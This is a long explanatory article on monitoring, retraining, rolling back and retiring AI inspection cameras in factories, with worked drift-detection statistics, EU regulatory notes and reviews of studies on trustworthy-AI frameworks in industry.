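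The decline can be steep. *Trimming the Risk* (Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2024) describes two systems that inspect the print on popsicle sticks and glass bottles, respectively. Both had F1 scores of about 93% in validation, above the 90% that the engineers required for an on-site trial. During the trials, the scores fell to 45.7% for the sticks and 76.6% for the bottles. The team picked periods in which the models did especially badly, so these scores don't represent average performance.

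### What to monitor

| Signal | On the camera line | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Brightness, sharpness, lux reading, part type | A change may not affect any decision |
| Outputs | Share of rejects and unknowns, scores, response time | More rejects can mean more defects or a worse camera |
| Outcomes | Audits of accepted parts, known defective parts, customer returns | Escapes are rare, and returns arrive weeks late |
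| Operator overrides | Rejects that inspectors release, switches to manual inspection | Inspectors make mistakes too |

The model's confidence is a poor substitute for outcomes. When Abbassi and colleagues' bottle model made a mistake on site, its confidence was above the team's cut-off 93% of the time, compared with 70% for the sticks.

Faults can also start outside the model. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) warns that a new exposure setting, a hidden resize or dropped frames can change the model's input without any change to the application code. It recommends saving raw frames and counting dropped ones, so that engineers can tell a failing model from a failing data path. Most monitoring misses these faults. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources, which concentrated on the step from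 prepared input to model output, and none covered a whole production system.

### How a drift test works

A drift test compares recent data with a reference, such as the images from the first month after release. One common test, the population stability index (PSI), divides a quantity like image brightness into ranges and calculates

PSI = Σ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) · ln(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

*p*ᵢ is the share of reference images in range *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the share of recent images. The PSI is 0 when the two distributions are identical. If each of four ranges holds 25% of the reference images and the recent shares are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the PSI is 0.23, just above the usual alarm threshold of 0.2.

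Small samples exceed that threshold by chance. With ten ranges and a large reference set, PSI averages about 9/*n* for *n* images even when nothing has changed, which is 0.18 for 50 images and 0.045 for 200. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with no drift. With 50 records a day, PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days. With 150 it did so on about 12 days, with 200 on fewer than two, and with 300 on none. An hour's production of 417 parts should therefore be enough for the camera line, but the roughly 21 type C parts among them are too few for a separate hourly test.

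Very large samples cause the opposite problem. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, another common choice, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 10,000 images on each side and the usual 5% significance level, it raises an alarm at a gap of about 2 percentage points, which may not affect the camera's decisions.

A real shift in the images doesn't prove that the model is failing. In the bottle trial, a filter marked 59% of the images as unlike the original data. The model was wrong more often on the marked images (42%) than on the rest (19%), but it still got most of the marked images right.

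### A lamp that nobody suspected

Suppose a technician fits a lamp of a different colour. The light sensor still reads 1,000 lux, so every input check passes, but the camera now misses 6% of defective parts instead of 2% and rejects 3% of good parts instead of 1%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False rejects per day | 99 | 297 |
| Escapes per day | 2 | 6 |
| All rejects per day | 197 | 391 |
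| Average gap between escapes found by auditing 200 accepted parts a day | 25 days | 8 days |
| Misses per week when 50 known defective parts pass the camera each day | 7 | 21 |

Inspectors notice the false rejects within a shift, because re-inspecting the 198 extra parts takes more than six and a half hours a day, but nobody notices the four extra escapes. Relaxing the threshold, the obvious remedy for the false rejects, would let even more defective parts through.

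The reject count alone doesn't show the cause. If a worn tool had raised the defect rate from 1% to 3%, an unchanged camera would also have rejected 391 parts a day, but the inspectors would have confirmed about 75% of those rejects as defective, compared with only 24% with the new lamp.

Auditing 200 accepted parts a day at two minutes each takes nearly seven hours, and after a month the plant would have found about four escapes instead of the expected one. Passing known defective parts through the camera is much faster, since 50 parts take about seven minutes of line time. If the plant raises an alarm at 14 or more misses a week, a camera that is working normally will trigger it about once every year and a half, while the camera under the new lamp has a 96% chance of triggering it in the first full week.

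That calculation assumes different parts each day. If the same 50 go through every time, the camera will tend to miss the same one, so seven misses a week are one miss counted seven times. The plant can rotate through the 500 defective parts from the acceptance test, as long as the supplier never trains on them. It should also compare each part's score with its earlier score. If nearly all the scores have dropped, the plant can see the change on the first day, before many parts fall below the threshold. The parts need clear marks and their own container at the end of the line, or the test will cause escapes.

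The audit is still useful because a stock of known defects doesn't include new kinds. If steel from a new supplier has a kind of crack nobody has seen before, only the audit or a customer will find it.

### Alarms that staff will keep answering

If each of 20 signals has a 5% chance of a false alarm per day, staff will get one false alarm a day on average and will soon stop checking them. Dividing the 5% by the number of signals, known as the Bonferroni correction, cuts this to about one every 20 days. Singh says the correction greatly reduces false alarms but also lowers sensitivity. However, the false alarm counts in the paper's tables are identical with and without the correction, so we can't tell from its data how well the correction works.

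*Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) suggests acting only when a signal exceeds its threshold for several consecutive periods. The chance of three false alarms in a row is about one in 8,000 if the periods are independent, but on a real production line they seldom are, because one odd batch can affect a whole morning. Waiting for three periods also delays the response to a real fault, so the rule suits slow changes in brightness but not a camera that has stopped sending images.

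Thresholds should also reflect how much the plant varies on ordinary days. *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025) argues that fixed thresholds don't work for industrial data and proposes learning the normal amount of change from the data. A plant can do something similar by calculating the PSI between pairs of past days without known problems and setting the alarm threshold above 99% of those values.

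*Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) recommends refreshing the reference images on a schedule, because yarn lots and dye batches change what counts as normal. These refreshes can hide a slow decline. If the reference is updated every week, a lamp that loses 1% of its brightness a week never triggers an alert, although it has lost 40% after a year. The plant should therefore also compare new images with the original reference, which stays fixed.

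Each alarm needs a person, an action and a deadline. For example, if the confirmed share of rejects stays below 35% for one shift, the shift engineer runs 50 known defective parts within an hour. CISA recommends showing statistical process control charts, which factories already use for their machines, on the operators' existing screens. If an alarm has gone off ten times and nobody had a reason to act, the plant should change or delete it. Naveed and colleagues found that software does most of the detecting, while investigation and response still depend heavily on people, so each new alarm takes up somebody's time.

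### What monitoring has caught on real lines

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that inserted and soldered cables on a live motor line, producing 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes. The camera images weren't sharp enough to show when a cable had got stuck, so the engineers put a force sensor under the motor to detect this. When the force was too high, the robot pulled the cable back by a few millimetres and tried again.

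Two of the 324 insertions failed because the software that checks whether a cable is fully in place gave its signal too early, and the cables later came loose. Kim and colleagues report a 99.4% success rate per insertion. If the two failures were in different motors, 1.9% of the motors had a failed insertion.

*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a pilot at a Silverline factory where glare and shadows from overhead lights on metal and glass made the defect model perform worse. The team added and repositioned lights, fitted a polarising lens and added training images taken under the new lighting. An operator still had to check every area the model flagged.

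A plant can find out beforehand which sensor failures matter. *Long Horizon Transformer Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (2026) used two years of data from nine plants belonging to one organisation. The system still detected roughly 94% or more of faults when any single non-thermal sensor was removed, so a plant using such a system can repair one broken non-thermal sensor without a shutdown.

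There is little other evidence of this kind. The review by Naveed and colleagues includes 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 include no formal evaluation, and only nine tested the method or tool in live production. Buyers of monitoring software should ask the vendor which real faults the software has found and how many false alarms it raised.

### Whether to retrain

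Retraining is often the wrong first response. In the lamp example, refitting the old type of lamp takes ten minutes and restores the conditions in which the camera passed its tests. A model retrained under the wrong lamp would need new tests, and would fail when someone fitted the correct type again.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for choosing between retraining a model, alerting a person and restoring an earlier model. The system may retrain only if a drift test has fired, enough recent data have correct labels, and the model's measured performance has dropped. If there are signs of drift but one of these conditions fails, the system alerts a person and keeps the old model. A retrained model must pass two trial stages before it replaces the old one. If it fails, the system restores the old model. If corrupt data caused the rollback,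 the system waits until the data recover or a long time limit passes before it retrains again.

The team had predicted that the procedure would never do meaningfully worse than simpler policies, but tests on 13 data streams didn't bear this out. When retraining cost little, policies that retrained often did better. When it cost more, the procedure did better on four of the streams than periodic retraining, retraining after every drift alarm, and doing nothing, but only within limited ranges of cost. It also retrained less often before any real drift had begun, an eighth to a third as often as the policy that followed every alarm. But it did worse than frequent retraining on the stream with corrupted data, the case that rollback was meant to handle.

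At the lowest retraining cost tested, where one retraining cost as much as one wrong prediction, dropping the trial stages improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams. No plant can retrain at that cost. If each retraining requires a new acceptance test, it costs far more than a single false reject, so the results for expensive retraining are the relevant ones, and a plant should keep the trial stages.

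#### Which data to use

*Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes retraining on a sliding window, which contains only the newest data, from retraining on the full history. A short window is risky for rare defects because one month contains only about 15 cracked type C parts, and the cracks from earlier years would drop out of the training set.

Letting the model label its own new training data saves work, but the defective parts it misses enter the data as good ones. Abbassi and colleagues reduced this problem with two filters. The first removes images on which the model has low confidence, and the second removes those that differ too much from the original data. Less than 9% wrong labels got through, and training on the remaining images improved results on site by up to 14%. The team checked the new model on both old and new images, because a model can lose its earlier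 abilities as it adapts. Filters don't replace inspectors when the target is a 2% miss rate, and the second filter also discards the unfamiliar images from which the model could learn most.

### When a changed model is a new system

In engineering terms, any change to the model's parameters creates a new version with unmeasured error rates. How much to retest depends on the change. The plant and the supplier can agree on a table like this one before the first update.

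| Change | Smallest sensible check |
|---|---|
| New lamp or lens of the same type | 50 known defective and 50 good parts, compared one by one with their earlier scores |
| Different lamp, lens or camera driver | All 500 defective parts, good parts, and the edges of the operating domain |
| New threshold | Both error rates recalculated from stored scores, then a trial alongside the old threshold |
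| Retrained model for the same parts and defects | A new acceptance test, a comparison on the target hardware, then shadow running |
| New part type or new use | Scoping, hazard analysis and everything after them |

The check in the second row would have revealed the problem with the new lamp on the day the technician fitted it. Running 500 defective parts past the camera takes a little over an hour, and the camera would have missed about 30 of them instead of 10.

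Under the EU AI Act, a change to a high-risk system is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements, or if it alters the intended purpose the provider had assessed. The system then needs a new assessment. According to SysArt's consultancy-style interpretation, retraining within limits that the provider documented in advance typically doesn't count, but a fundamentally different data distribution or significantly altered performance might. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026) still described as in development.

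datalawgy notes in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that whoever makes such a modification can take on the provider's duties. A plant that retrains its worker-ranking software could therefore become legally responsible for the whole system. The Machinery Regulation has its own test, which matters more for the camera that stops the robot. The test is whether an unplanned change, physical or digital, creates a hazard or increases a risk, so that the machine needs new protective measures.

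Neither test applies to retraining the ordinary inspection camera, because it is not high-risk and does not protect people. The customer's contract may still require notice when the inspection method changes, and car makers in particular often insist on this.

#### Rolling back

A rollback has to restore the old model file along with its threshold, stored reference images, resizing software and camera settings, so the plant should save all of these together under one release number. Returning to the old model won't help if the line has changed. For example, the old version misses 6% under the new lamp.

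Going back also does nothing about parts that have already passed. If the plant finds the lamp problem after a week, it will have accepted about 67,000 parts, about 42 of them defective. Storing every image for two weeks takes about 700 gigabytes and lets the supplier check the images again once it has a model that works under the new light. The supplier can then list the suspicious serial numbers, so that inspectors don't have to search all 67,000 parts.

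### Frequent updates and certified configurations

An approval applies to one fixed version of the system, but conditions on the line change every few weeks. The work of gathering evidence makes this conflict worse. To collect 500 new defective parts without relying on the reject bin, inspectors have to examine about 50,000 parts under a microscope, which takes about 1,700 hours, roughly one inspector's working year. A plant that updated its camera every quarter would need four inspectors just for the tests.

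Thales considers repeating the whole lifecycle for every update infeasible and proposes two answers. One is runtime assurance, which is software that watches the running system. On the camera line, it could check that the part in each image matches the production order. Thales adds that such checks must not use so much computing power that they slow the system down. Runtime assurance makes updates less urgent, because the line can send unfamiliar parts to an inspector while the supplier works on a new version. Like the other safeguards around the camera, it doesn't catch ordinary escapes. The early signal on the motor line shows that the checks also need testing.

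The second is incremental qualification, in which engineers re-examine only what a change could have affected. Thales wants industry and the approving authorities to agree how much safety evidence an urgent update may omit, and to report the resulting risk to whoever must accept it. In ordinary software, engineers can often trace which functions a change affects, but retraining a neural network can change every parameter. A model that has improved on shiny parts may therefore have got worse on scratched, dull ones. Until someone shows how to rule that out, most of the evidence engineers can reuse will concern what surrounds the model, such as the guards, the fallback and the hazard analysis.

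A different approach leaves the approved model unchanged and corrects its output. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) does this for soft sensors, which estimate quantities that a plant can't measure continuously, such as the concentration of a slurry. Collecting new samples, analysing them in a laboratory and retraining the model can take hours or days, and a biased estimate may cause wrong control actions in the meantime. The method limits the size of each correction, and reduces it or returns to the original estimate when the evidence conflicts or the new conditions differ too much from known ones.

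This approach is attractive because a correction that can never exceed 2%, for example, lets engineers check in advance whether the process tolerates an extra error of 2%. But the process responds to the corrected value, which the original approval didn't cover. The correction therefore needs its own approval, including for the case in which it is as wrong as the limit allows.

### Logs, incidents and who does what

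An investigator should be able to reconstruct any decision. For each part, the camera system can log the serial number, time, release number, threshold, score, decision, light level and image checksum, and later add what the inspector did and why. At one kilobyte per part, the log takes up less than 4 gigabytes a year, so there is no need to record less. CISA also advises keeping an inventory of AI components and everything that depends on them, so staff can see what else to check when the camera fails.

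Lupo and colleagues note that organisations rarely link logs systematically to the claims they make about a system. They propose that a failed check should invalidate the particular claim it supports. On the camera line, the alarm at 14 misses a week could suspend the assurance case's claim that the camera misses fewer than 3.5% of defective parts. Accepted parts would then need a second inspection until the quality manager reinstated the claim.

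An incident report for the lamp would cover what changed, when it began, how many parts it affected, how staff found it and why nobody found it sooner. The last answer is the most useful. Nobody found the change sooner because the purchasing system listed the two lamps as equivalent and changing a lamp required no test, and blaming the technician would fix neither fault.

Near misses are also worth reporting. If a laser scanner stops the robot because someone has come close, engineers can check whether the robot's camera had detected that person. If it hadn't, they have found a failure that hurt nobody and would otherwise have gone unrecorded.

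The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to tell the authorities about serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to property, normally within 15 days and sooner in the most serious cases. Providers must also report serious incidents that happen in trials before the product is on sale. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider that tests a system in real conditions must reduce the danger immediately after a serious incident or suspend the test.

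In many failures, no single company is clearly responsible. Suppose the integrator, the firm that installed the line, updates the camera driver, and the new driver changes the exposure. The supplier can truthfully say that the model is unchanged, the integrator that the camera works, and the plant that it changed nothing. CISA asks owners to define these roles clearly, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an incident. A contract could divide the roles as follows.

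| Task | Supplier | Integrator | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light and lens | States the permitted range | Installs the sensors | Cleans, replaces and checks |
| Driver and image processing | Specifies the image format | Announces and tests every update | Approves the date |
| Retraining | Trains the model and documents the change | Repeats the tests on the target hardware | Accepts or refuses the version |
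| Known defective parts | Receives the results, never the parts | Provides a way to run them | Owns and runs them |
| Incident | Analyses the model within an agreed time | Supplies the controller's logs | Blocks parts, informs the customer, leads the inquiry |
| End of support | Gives two years' notice | Removes connections and accounts | Keeps the records |

### Retiring the system

A plant should decide in advance what would make it withdraw the camera. Good reasons include failing to meet the error limits twice after a repair, the end of the supplier's security updates, and the departure of the last person able to test a new version. The part may also go out of production, or a simpler method may become good enough. Without such a list, an installed system tends to stay in use because only removing it requires a decision.

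The successor should run in shadow mode before the plant removes the old camera. The integrator then closes the old camera's network connections and remote accounts, because these are easy to forget and an attacker could use them. The plant asks the supplier in writing which of the plant's images it still holds and whether it has used them to train models for other customers. Deleting the images doesn't remove what those models learned from them, so the plant and the supplier should agree on these uses in the purchase contract.

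#### What to keep

| Record | How long | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision log for each part | While the parts are in use, plus the period for legal claims | Shows which version accepted a part that later failed |
| Every released version with its settings and software | The same | Allows someone to repeat a decision |
| Test results, assurance case, incident reports | The same | Shows what the plant knew when it approved the version |
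| Images of rejects and the random sample | Until the successor has passed its tests, then a selection | Training and testing the successor |
| Images of people | Until the deletion date, unless an open case requires them | Data protection law |

The EU's new product liability directive allows claims for up to ten years, or up to 25 if an injury is slow to appear. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

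Old files are often unreadable, a problem that the frameworks leave to the plant. Plain-text logs will probably outlast any database program. To check the model, the plant can store 20 images with their original scores and have someone restore the model on a current computer once a year, rerun the images and compare the scores. This can reveal a problem before the model is needed in a lawsuit. If the scores no longer match or the software won't start, the plant can keep an old computer running or accept that only the log remains.

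#### Getting the old skills back

If inspectors take over from the camera, each shift needs at least two, because one would have to judge a part every 8.6 seconds without a break. The plant also has to know how well they detect defects now. Before the handover, it can have each inspector check a few hundred parts, some with known defects. If they miss 5% of defects, as in the earlier example, escapes rise from two a day to five, and the plant may need the customer's agreement. A second inspection of every part would help, but less than one might expect, because two people tend to overlook the same faint cracks.

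New inspectors also need the old magnifiers, bench lamps and sample parts that show the largest acceptable scratch. The labelling guide from data preparation can serve as their training manual, and they can practise on the 500 known defective parts.

Old control equipment kept as a backup needs regular testing. Suppose a model has set a furnace's temperature for eight years and nobody has adjusted the conventional controller in that time. The furnace has aged, so the controller's settings no longer fit it. Running the furnace on the conventional controller for a day every few months would reveal this while the model can still take over again.

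## What happens when companies apply the frameworks

Almost nobody has measured whether companies that use a framework build better AI systems. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, 28 used surveys, 26 used workshops, and only two ran controlled experiments.

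The lack of experiments matters because careful companies are probably more likely to adopt a framework. If their systems turn out well, the framework may have contributed little. A convincing study would give similar projects to teams with and without the framework and count the errors. In *Towards a process for Trustworthy AI systems development*, Braga plans such a comparison for a process that adds trustworthiness tasks to every phase of a project, but it had not been carried out when the paper was written.

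Interviews can still reveal changes in habits. According to Deng and colleagues, before 2023 most fairness testing depended on individual advocates, and some developers discovered biases by chance. In later studies, many practitioners describe regular procedures, and for some, good documentation counts towards their performance targets. In one study, 26 people interviewed in both 2020 and 2023 felt that their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Most of this research covers software and technology companies in the US and Europe. Only nine studies included participants from Asia, where much of the world's manufacturing takes place.

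Deng and colleagues found companies in finance, human resources and healthcare that officially required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. An auditor who read only the companies' procedures would have missed this problem.

### The POLARIS survey and project

In *POLARIS*, Baldassarre, Kalinowski and colleagues (2024) surveyed practitioners, built a framework from the results and tried it on a real project. They contacted 45 professionals at companies they already worked with, and 34 completed the survey. All of them had dealt with trustworthiness in some form, so they were probably more interested in it than the average developer.

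Attention to trustworthiness faded as projects went on. Of the 34 people, 22 addressed at least one trustworthiness principle during design, 16 during development, 10 during testing and only 7 during deployment. When a trustworthiness problem came up, half did not try to solve it, about 12 tackled it themselves, and the rest passed it to someone else. Among those who tried, seven of 12 (58.3%) said that a solution took too much time, and six (50%) said that it was likely to reduce performance. With so few people, this is weak evidence about companies in general.

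The resulting framework is a set of spreadsheets on explainability, fairness, security and privacy. Users select a project phase and a problem, and get a list of actions. For a designer worried about tampered labels, for example, the list includes checking how reliable the data sources are. The content comes from seven existing guides. Good sources were scarce because only 5.7% of the 138 frameworks in an earlier review covered every phase of development.

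A small IT company then used POLARIS to build an image recognition system for a public body. The system only makes suggestions, and each one comes with a graphical explanation for the person who decides. The developers had very few images of their own, so they assembled a training set from four public datasets. Six team members, from the business analyst to the monitoring engineer, commented aloud while they used the spreadsheets.

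In response to their comments, the researchers added filters to POLARIS, merged duplicate advice and deleted guidelines that nobody could turn into a task. They also moved the choice of monitoring indicators to the design phase, because a missing measurement can be expensive to add later. Guidance on monitoring remained the least concrete part of the framework.

None of this shows that POLARIS improved the product, because nobody built a comparable system without it or measured errors before and after. Human decisions and explained suggestions, the two features an outsider would most readily credit to a trustworthiness framework, were already in the project's requirements.

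Some of the deletions may also have gone too far. The researchers dropped "construct validity" (whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to) because they found no concrete advice on it. But construct validity was the problem with the delivery forecasts described earlier, which treated the date when staff logged a delivery as the date it arrived.

### What practitioners said in 2026

*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* draws on interviews with 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. They develop software with generative AI or build generative AI into products, in fields including telecoms, cars, defence, energy and banking. They largely agreed that a trustworthy system behaves as intended, does so consistently and does nothing else, but they differed on how to establish that trust. The table lists their four approaches alongside measures for the invented inspection camera.

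| Approach | What trust rests on | Example from the interviews | On the camera line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Results in use | A maker of airline crew-planning software keeps measuring outcomes | Audits of accepted parts |
| Engineering | Staged tests and approvals | A subsea consultant divides "one-button" operation of an underwater vehicle into some 250 parts | The acceptance test |
| Statistical | An agreed margin of error | A defence architect accepts varying wording if the facts are correct | The 2% limit on escapes |
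| Containment | Safeguards around a model that nobody trusts | A government platform never shows the model raw personal data | The separate safety controller |

The study turns these interviews into a "health check" with eight dimensions, including how much authority the AI has, how the organisation tests it, and whether staff keep their skills. Each dimension has five levels, but a higher level isn't necessarily better. Its central hypothesis is that trouble starts when the AI's authority exceeds the organisation's testing, data controls, containment and oversight. A plant that let the camera accept parts before the acceptance test would have this problem. Having more of these safeguards than the AI's authority requires wastes money, as might happen at a plant that paid two inspectors to re-check every decorative cap.

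The hypothesis is plausible but untested. Each organisation's position also depends on what its own staff said, and some of the upper levels describe ambitions. For example, no interviewee put their organisation at either of the top two levels for sustaining staff skills.

The interviews do include some rules that changed a system's design. A bank requires a person to approve the AI's output, so its AI assists staff rather than acting alone. The government team decided that the model must never receive raw personal data, so its software masks the data first. The researchers didn't inspect these systems, but the accounts are believable because each rule is specific about what the system may not do, rather than leaving developers to decide that, as "respect privacy" would.

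Detailed standards aren't enough to establish trustworthiness either. An architect of driver-assistance systems, whose target is at most one failure in 100 million hours, said of his field, "We don't have trustworthiness at all, actually." He thought the methods for proving safety were several steps behind the products.

### Thirteen frameworks on paper

Lupo and colleagues examined thirteen audit and assurance frameworks, which they selected from 20,973 search records after reading 124 papers in full. They rated each framework from 0 to 5 on governance, operations and audit, and gave credit only for explicit instructions. Advice to keep a risk register, for example, earned less credit than a specification of what the register must contain.

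The NIST framework and the European checklist ALTAI did comparatively well on governance, typically reaching level 2. Both scored 0 on audit because neither defines a method for reaching a verdict. Audit procedures such as SMACTR and capAI reached level 2 on audit but mostly rely on documents for evidence. Some technical proposals collect evidence continuously but set no thresholds for judging it. None of the thirteen was ready for continuous assurance.

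These scores are based on the documents, not on how companies apply them. The scale also gives higher scores for automation, which a plant with a fixed camera model may not need. The zeros for audit are more relevant to buyers, since they confirm that buyers can learn little about a supplier's camera from its claim to follow the NIST framework.

### Which dimensions researchers study

Vyhmeister and Castañe (2024), in *When Industry meets Trustworthy AI*, counted how often research on industrial AI deals with each of the seven European requirements.

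| Requirement | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | 27.37% |
| Transparency | 22.63% |
| Privacy and data governance | 19.3% |
| Human agency and oversight | 16.3% |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 5.56% |
| Accountability | 4.9% |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 3.95% |

The papers date from 2012 to June 2022. To qualify, a paper had to cover at least one of the seven requirements and a topic in industrial AI or the technologies around it. Vyhmeister and Castañe judged this mainly from titles and read the abstract when in doubt. A paper on safe and transparent robots counted under both headings. The shares add up to 100%, so 27.37% is a share of all mentions, not of all papers. Small differences mean little, because another of the review's tallies reverses the order of privacy and transparency, with 108 mentions for privacy and 104 for transparency.

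Much of the interest in safety comes from robotics, which has 115 mentions among the applications, compared with 12 for predictive maintenance and 7 for quality control. Someone who builds an inspection camera could therefore find very little research on what trustworthiness means for it. According to Vyhmeister and Castañe, the figure for accountability is low because the subject lies between science and management and requires knowledge of both.

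The review classed only 10 of the papers as evaluations in real-world scenarios and 137 as validations, which tested an idea without putting it to practical use. None of the papers went beyond level 6 on the nine-level scale of technology readiness, where level 9 means that a system is running in its real environment. These counts stop in mid-2022, so they don't cover any progress factories have made since.

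Practitioners tend to prioritize privacy. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that compared the dimensions of trustworthy AI, and privacy came first in all of them. In the POLARIS survey, more respondents had worked on privacy than on any other dimension (20 of 34). European data protection law is the most likely reason, since practitioners in several countries said they had learned about the subject through it. These rankings are of little use for a camera that photographs only metal, where robustness matters far more than privacy.

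### Weld inspection at Renault

Renault's weld inspection is one of the best-documented attempts to apply a trustworthiness method in a factory. When Confiance AI announced its 2025 competition, an operator still inspected the welds every time, for legal reasons related to car users' safety. Renault wanted AI to check photographs of the welds first so the operator would have fewer to look at. The system had to miss as few defects as possible, especially on the more critical welds, and show the operator where to look for each defect it found.

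The Confiance.ai programme began with six use cases, including weld inspection. The partners used these cases to assess their first 20 tools and methods, according to *validating theoretical concepts on real world use cases*, a page from CEA-List, a French research institute in the programme. These included tools for measuring robustness and confidence intervals and for helping to build datasets. The programme also tried AIMOS, which runs metamorphic tests with blurred or badly exposed images. CEA-List used it on photographs of rear-axle welds to compare how reliable different models were on such images.

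The competition then opened the problem to anyone, with a first prize of €4,000. Confiance AI combined the results of its separate measures into one score. A single score allows entries to be ranked, but the ranking depends on how the measures are weighted. Under the competition's *Terms & Conditions*, the organisers could adjust the formula until the second phase began. That is reasonable in a contest, but a plant running an acceptance test should fix the limits before anyone submits a model.

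The dataset also limits what a test could prove, because it has only 500 images of defective welds from three seams, or about 167 per seam. Even a 2% limit, which is lenient for a weld that holds a car together, takes at least 149 defective examples to test, as with the camera. Testing each seam separately would therefore leave almost none for training.

The comparison of models shows which one handles blur best, but Renault's aim was to reduce the operator's work safely. To judge that, it would have to count how many welds the operator no longer inspects and how many defects then get through. After the four-year programme, an operator was still checking the welds. A good score on a fixed set of photographs covers only part of what Antoine Leblanc, an Industry 4.0 expert at Renault, requires of trustworthy AI. He says in IRT SystemX's *Designing trustworthy AI-based systems* that it must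 be possible to qualify the AI and that it must keep working well over time.

### Solder joints and a score for trust

A case from the electronics industry has more complete numbers. *SolderNet* (2022) describes a system that inspects solder joints with explainable AI. To compare the trustworthiness of candidate models, its developers calculated a NetTrustScore for each, which rewards confidence in correct answers and penalises confidence in wrong ones. Here are four of the seven models.

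| Model | Time | Accuracy | False rejects | Escapes | NetTrustScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attend-NeXt Large | 0.4 s | 91.1% | 5.0% | 3.9% | 0.904 |
| ConvNeXt Small | 12.0 s | 89.6% | 5.8% | 4.6% | 0.890 |
| MobileNetV3 Small | 1.6 s | 88.3% | 7.1% | 4.6% | 0.883 |
| MobileNetV2 | 4.1 s | 88.5% | 7.8% | 3.7% | 0.878 |

Attend-NeXt Large is the obvious choice, since it is the most accurate of the seven and one of the fastest. The trust score adds little to that decision because it follows accuracy closely. It changes the order only once, by placing MobileNetV3 Small above MobileNetV2, even though MobileNetV3 Small lets more defective joints through. A buyer who cares most about missed defects would have done better to use the column next to the trust score.

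For each model, accuracy, false rejects and escapes add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so the escape figures are shares of all the joints tested, not just the defective ones. An escape figure of 3.9% would mean that the model missed 7.8% of defects if half of the test joints were defective, and 19.5% if a fifth were. Calculated in the same way, the escape rate of the invented inspection camera would be 0.02% instead of 2%, and a supplier could truthfully quote either number.

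None of these figures covers what happens after installation. The trust score measures confidence on the test images, so it can't show how the model behaves under a different lamp or whether inspectors rely on it sensibly. The explanations need a separate test. According to *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), most papers on industrial inspection present heatmaps that appear to mark the right area, without checking that the marked pixels influenced the decision. A plant can roughly check this by covering the marked area and running the model again. If the model rejected a part as scratched and still gives it nearly the same score, the heatmap didn't explain the rejection.

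### Why principles fail to reach the product

Practitioners and researchers offer five main explanations, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The guidelines may be too vague. *From Guidelines to Practice* (Singer, Brecker and Sunyaev, 2024) points out that a guideline may require fairness without saying which of the many fairness metrics to use. The paper collects 34 groups of techniques from 39 papers to fill such gaps. The POLARIS team found the same problem when it tried to turn guidelines into tasks. But in the POLARIS survey, no respondent who had tackled a trustworthiness problem said that nobody knew how to solve it. Vagueness seems to be a bigger obstacle at the start of a project than when a particular fault turns up.

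The second explanation is the amount of work required. The direct survey evidence comes from about a dozen people, but a simple calculation supports it. Finding 149 defective parts without relying on the reject bin takes about 500 hours at a microscope, and a clearer guideline would not shorten that. Several of the practitioners interviewed in 2026 also said AI now produces work faster than people can check it.

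Studies repeatedly report a lack of skills. Deng and colleagues conclude that awareness has grown but that practitioners often still lack training and support. The evidence is mostly self-reported, and people seldom tell an interviewer that they have had enough training, but the complaint is consistent across roles and years. Some interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* expect the skills gap to get worse, because junior engineers who accept AI output may never learn to judge it.

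Responsibility is often divided. The POLARIS team deleted some guidelines because developers couldn't carry them out without a change in company policy, which leaves it unclear who will. The subsea consultant described one company's sensor mounted on another's vehicle, while a third company managed the data and a fourth owned the site in the pictures. Each company could agree that data quality needed looking after but assume it was another company's job. Nobody has counted how often this happens, so the evidence consists of good examples.

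The last explanation is that customers don't ask. The evidence for this is indirect but fairly strong, because companies tend to act when a customer asks for something specific or a law requires it. Privacy ranks first where data protection law is strict. German practitioners told researchers that their requirements for explainable models came partly from clients and regulation. The public body in the POLARIS project cared about AI ethics, and it got a system that explains its suggestions. However, no study has compared demanding customers with indifferent ones, and some customers don't know what to ask for. The defence architect, for example, said his buyers struggle to define an acceptable error rate.

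Of the explanations, a plant that buys AI can do the most about cost and demand. It can write a limit and a test into the contract and pay for the defective parts the test needs.

### Should each sector fill in the details?

Defenders of general frameworks reply that these frameworks omit numerical limits on purpose. They argue that a framework for every kind of AI should list the properties that matter and let people who know the application set the limits. A single limit on missed defects would be too strict for decorative caps and too lax for brake discs.

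The 2026 interviews support this. The driver-assistance architect's organisation and the maker of crew-planning software have broadly similar profiles in the health check, but a car's failures must be extremely rare, while an airline can correct a bad crew plan before anyone flies. Renault, for example, fills in the details by setting separate penalties for missed defects and false rejects. The car industry's ISO/PAS 8800 and NIST's planned profile for critical infrastructure do something similar for whole sectors.

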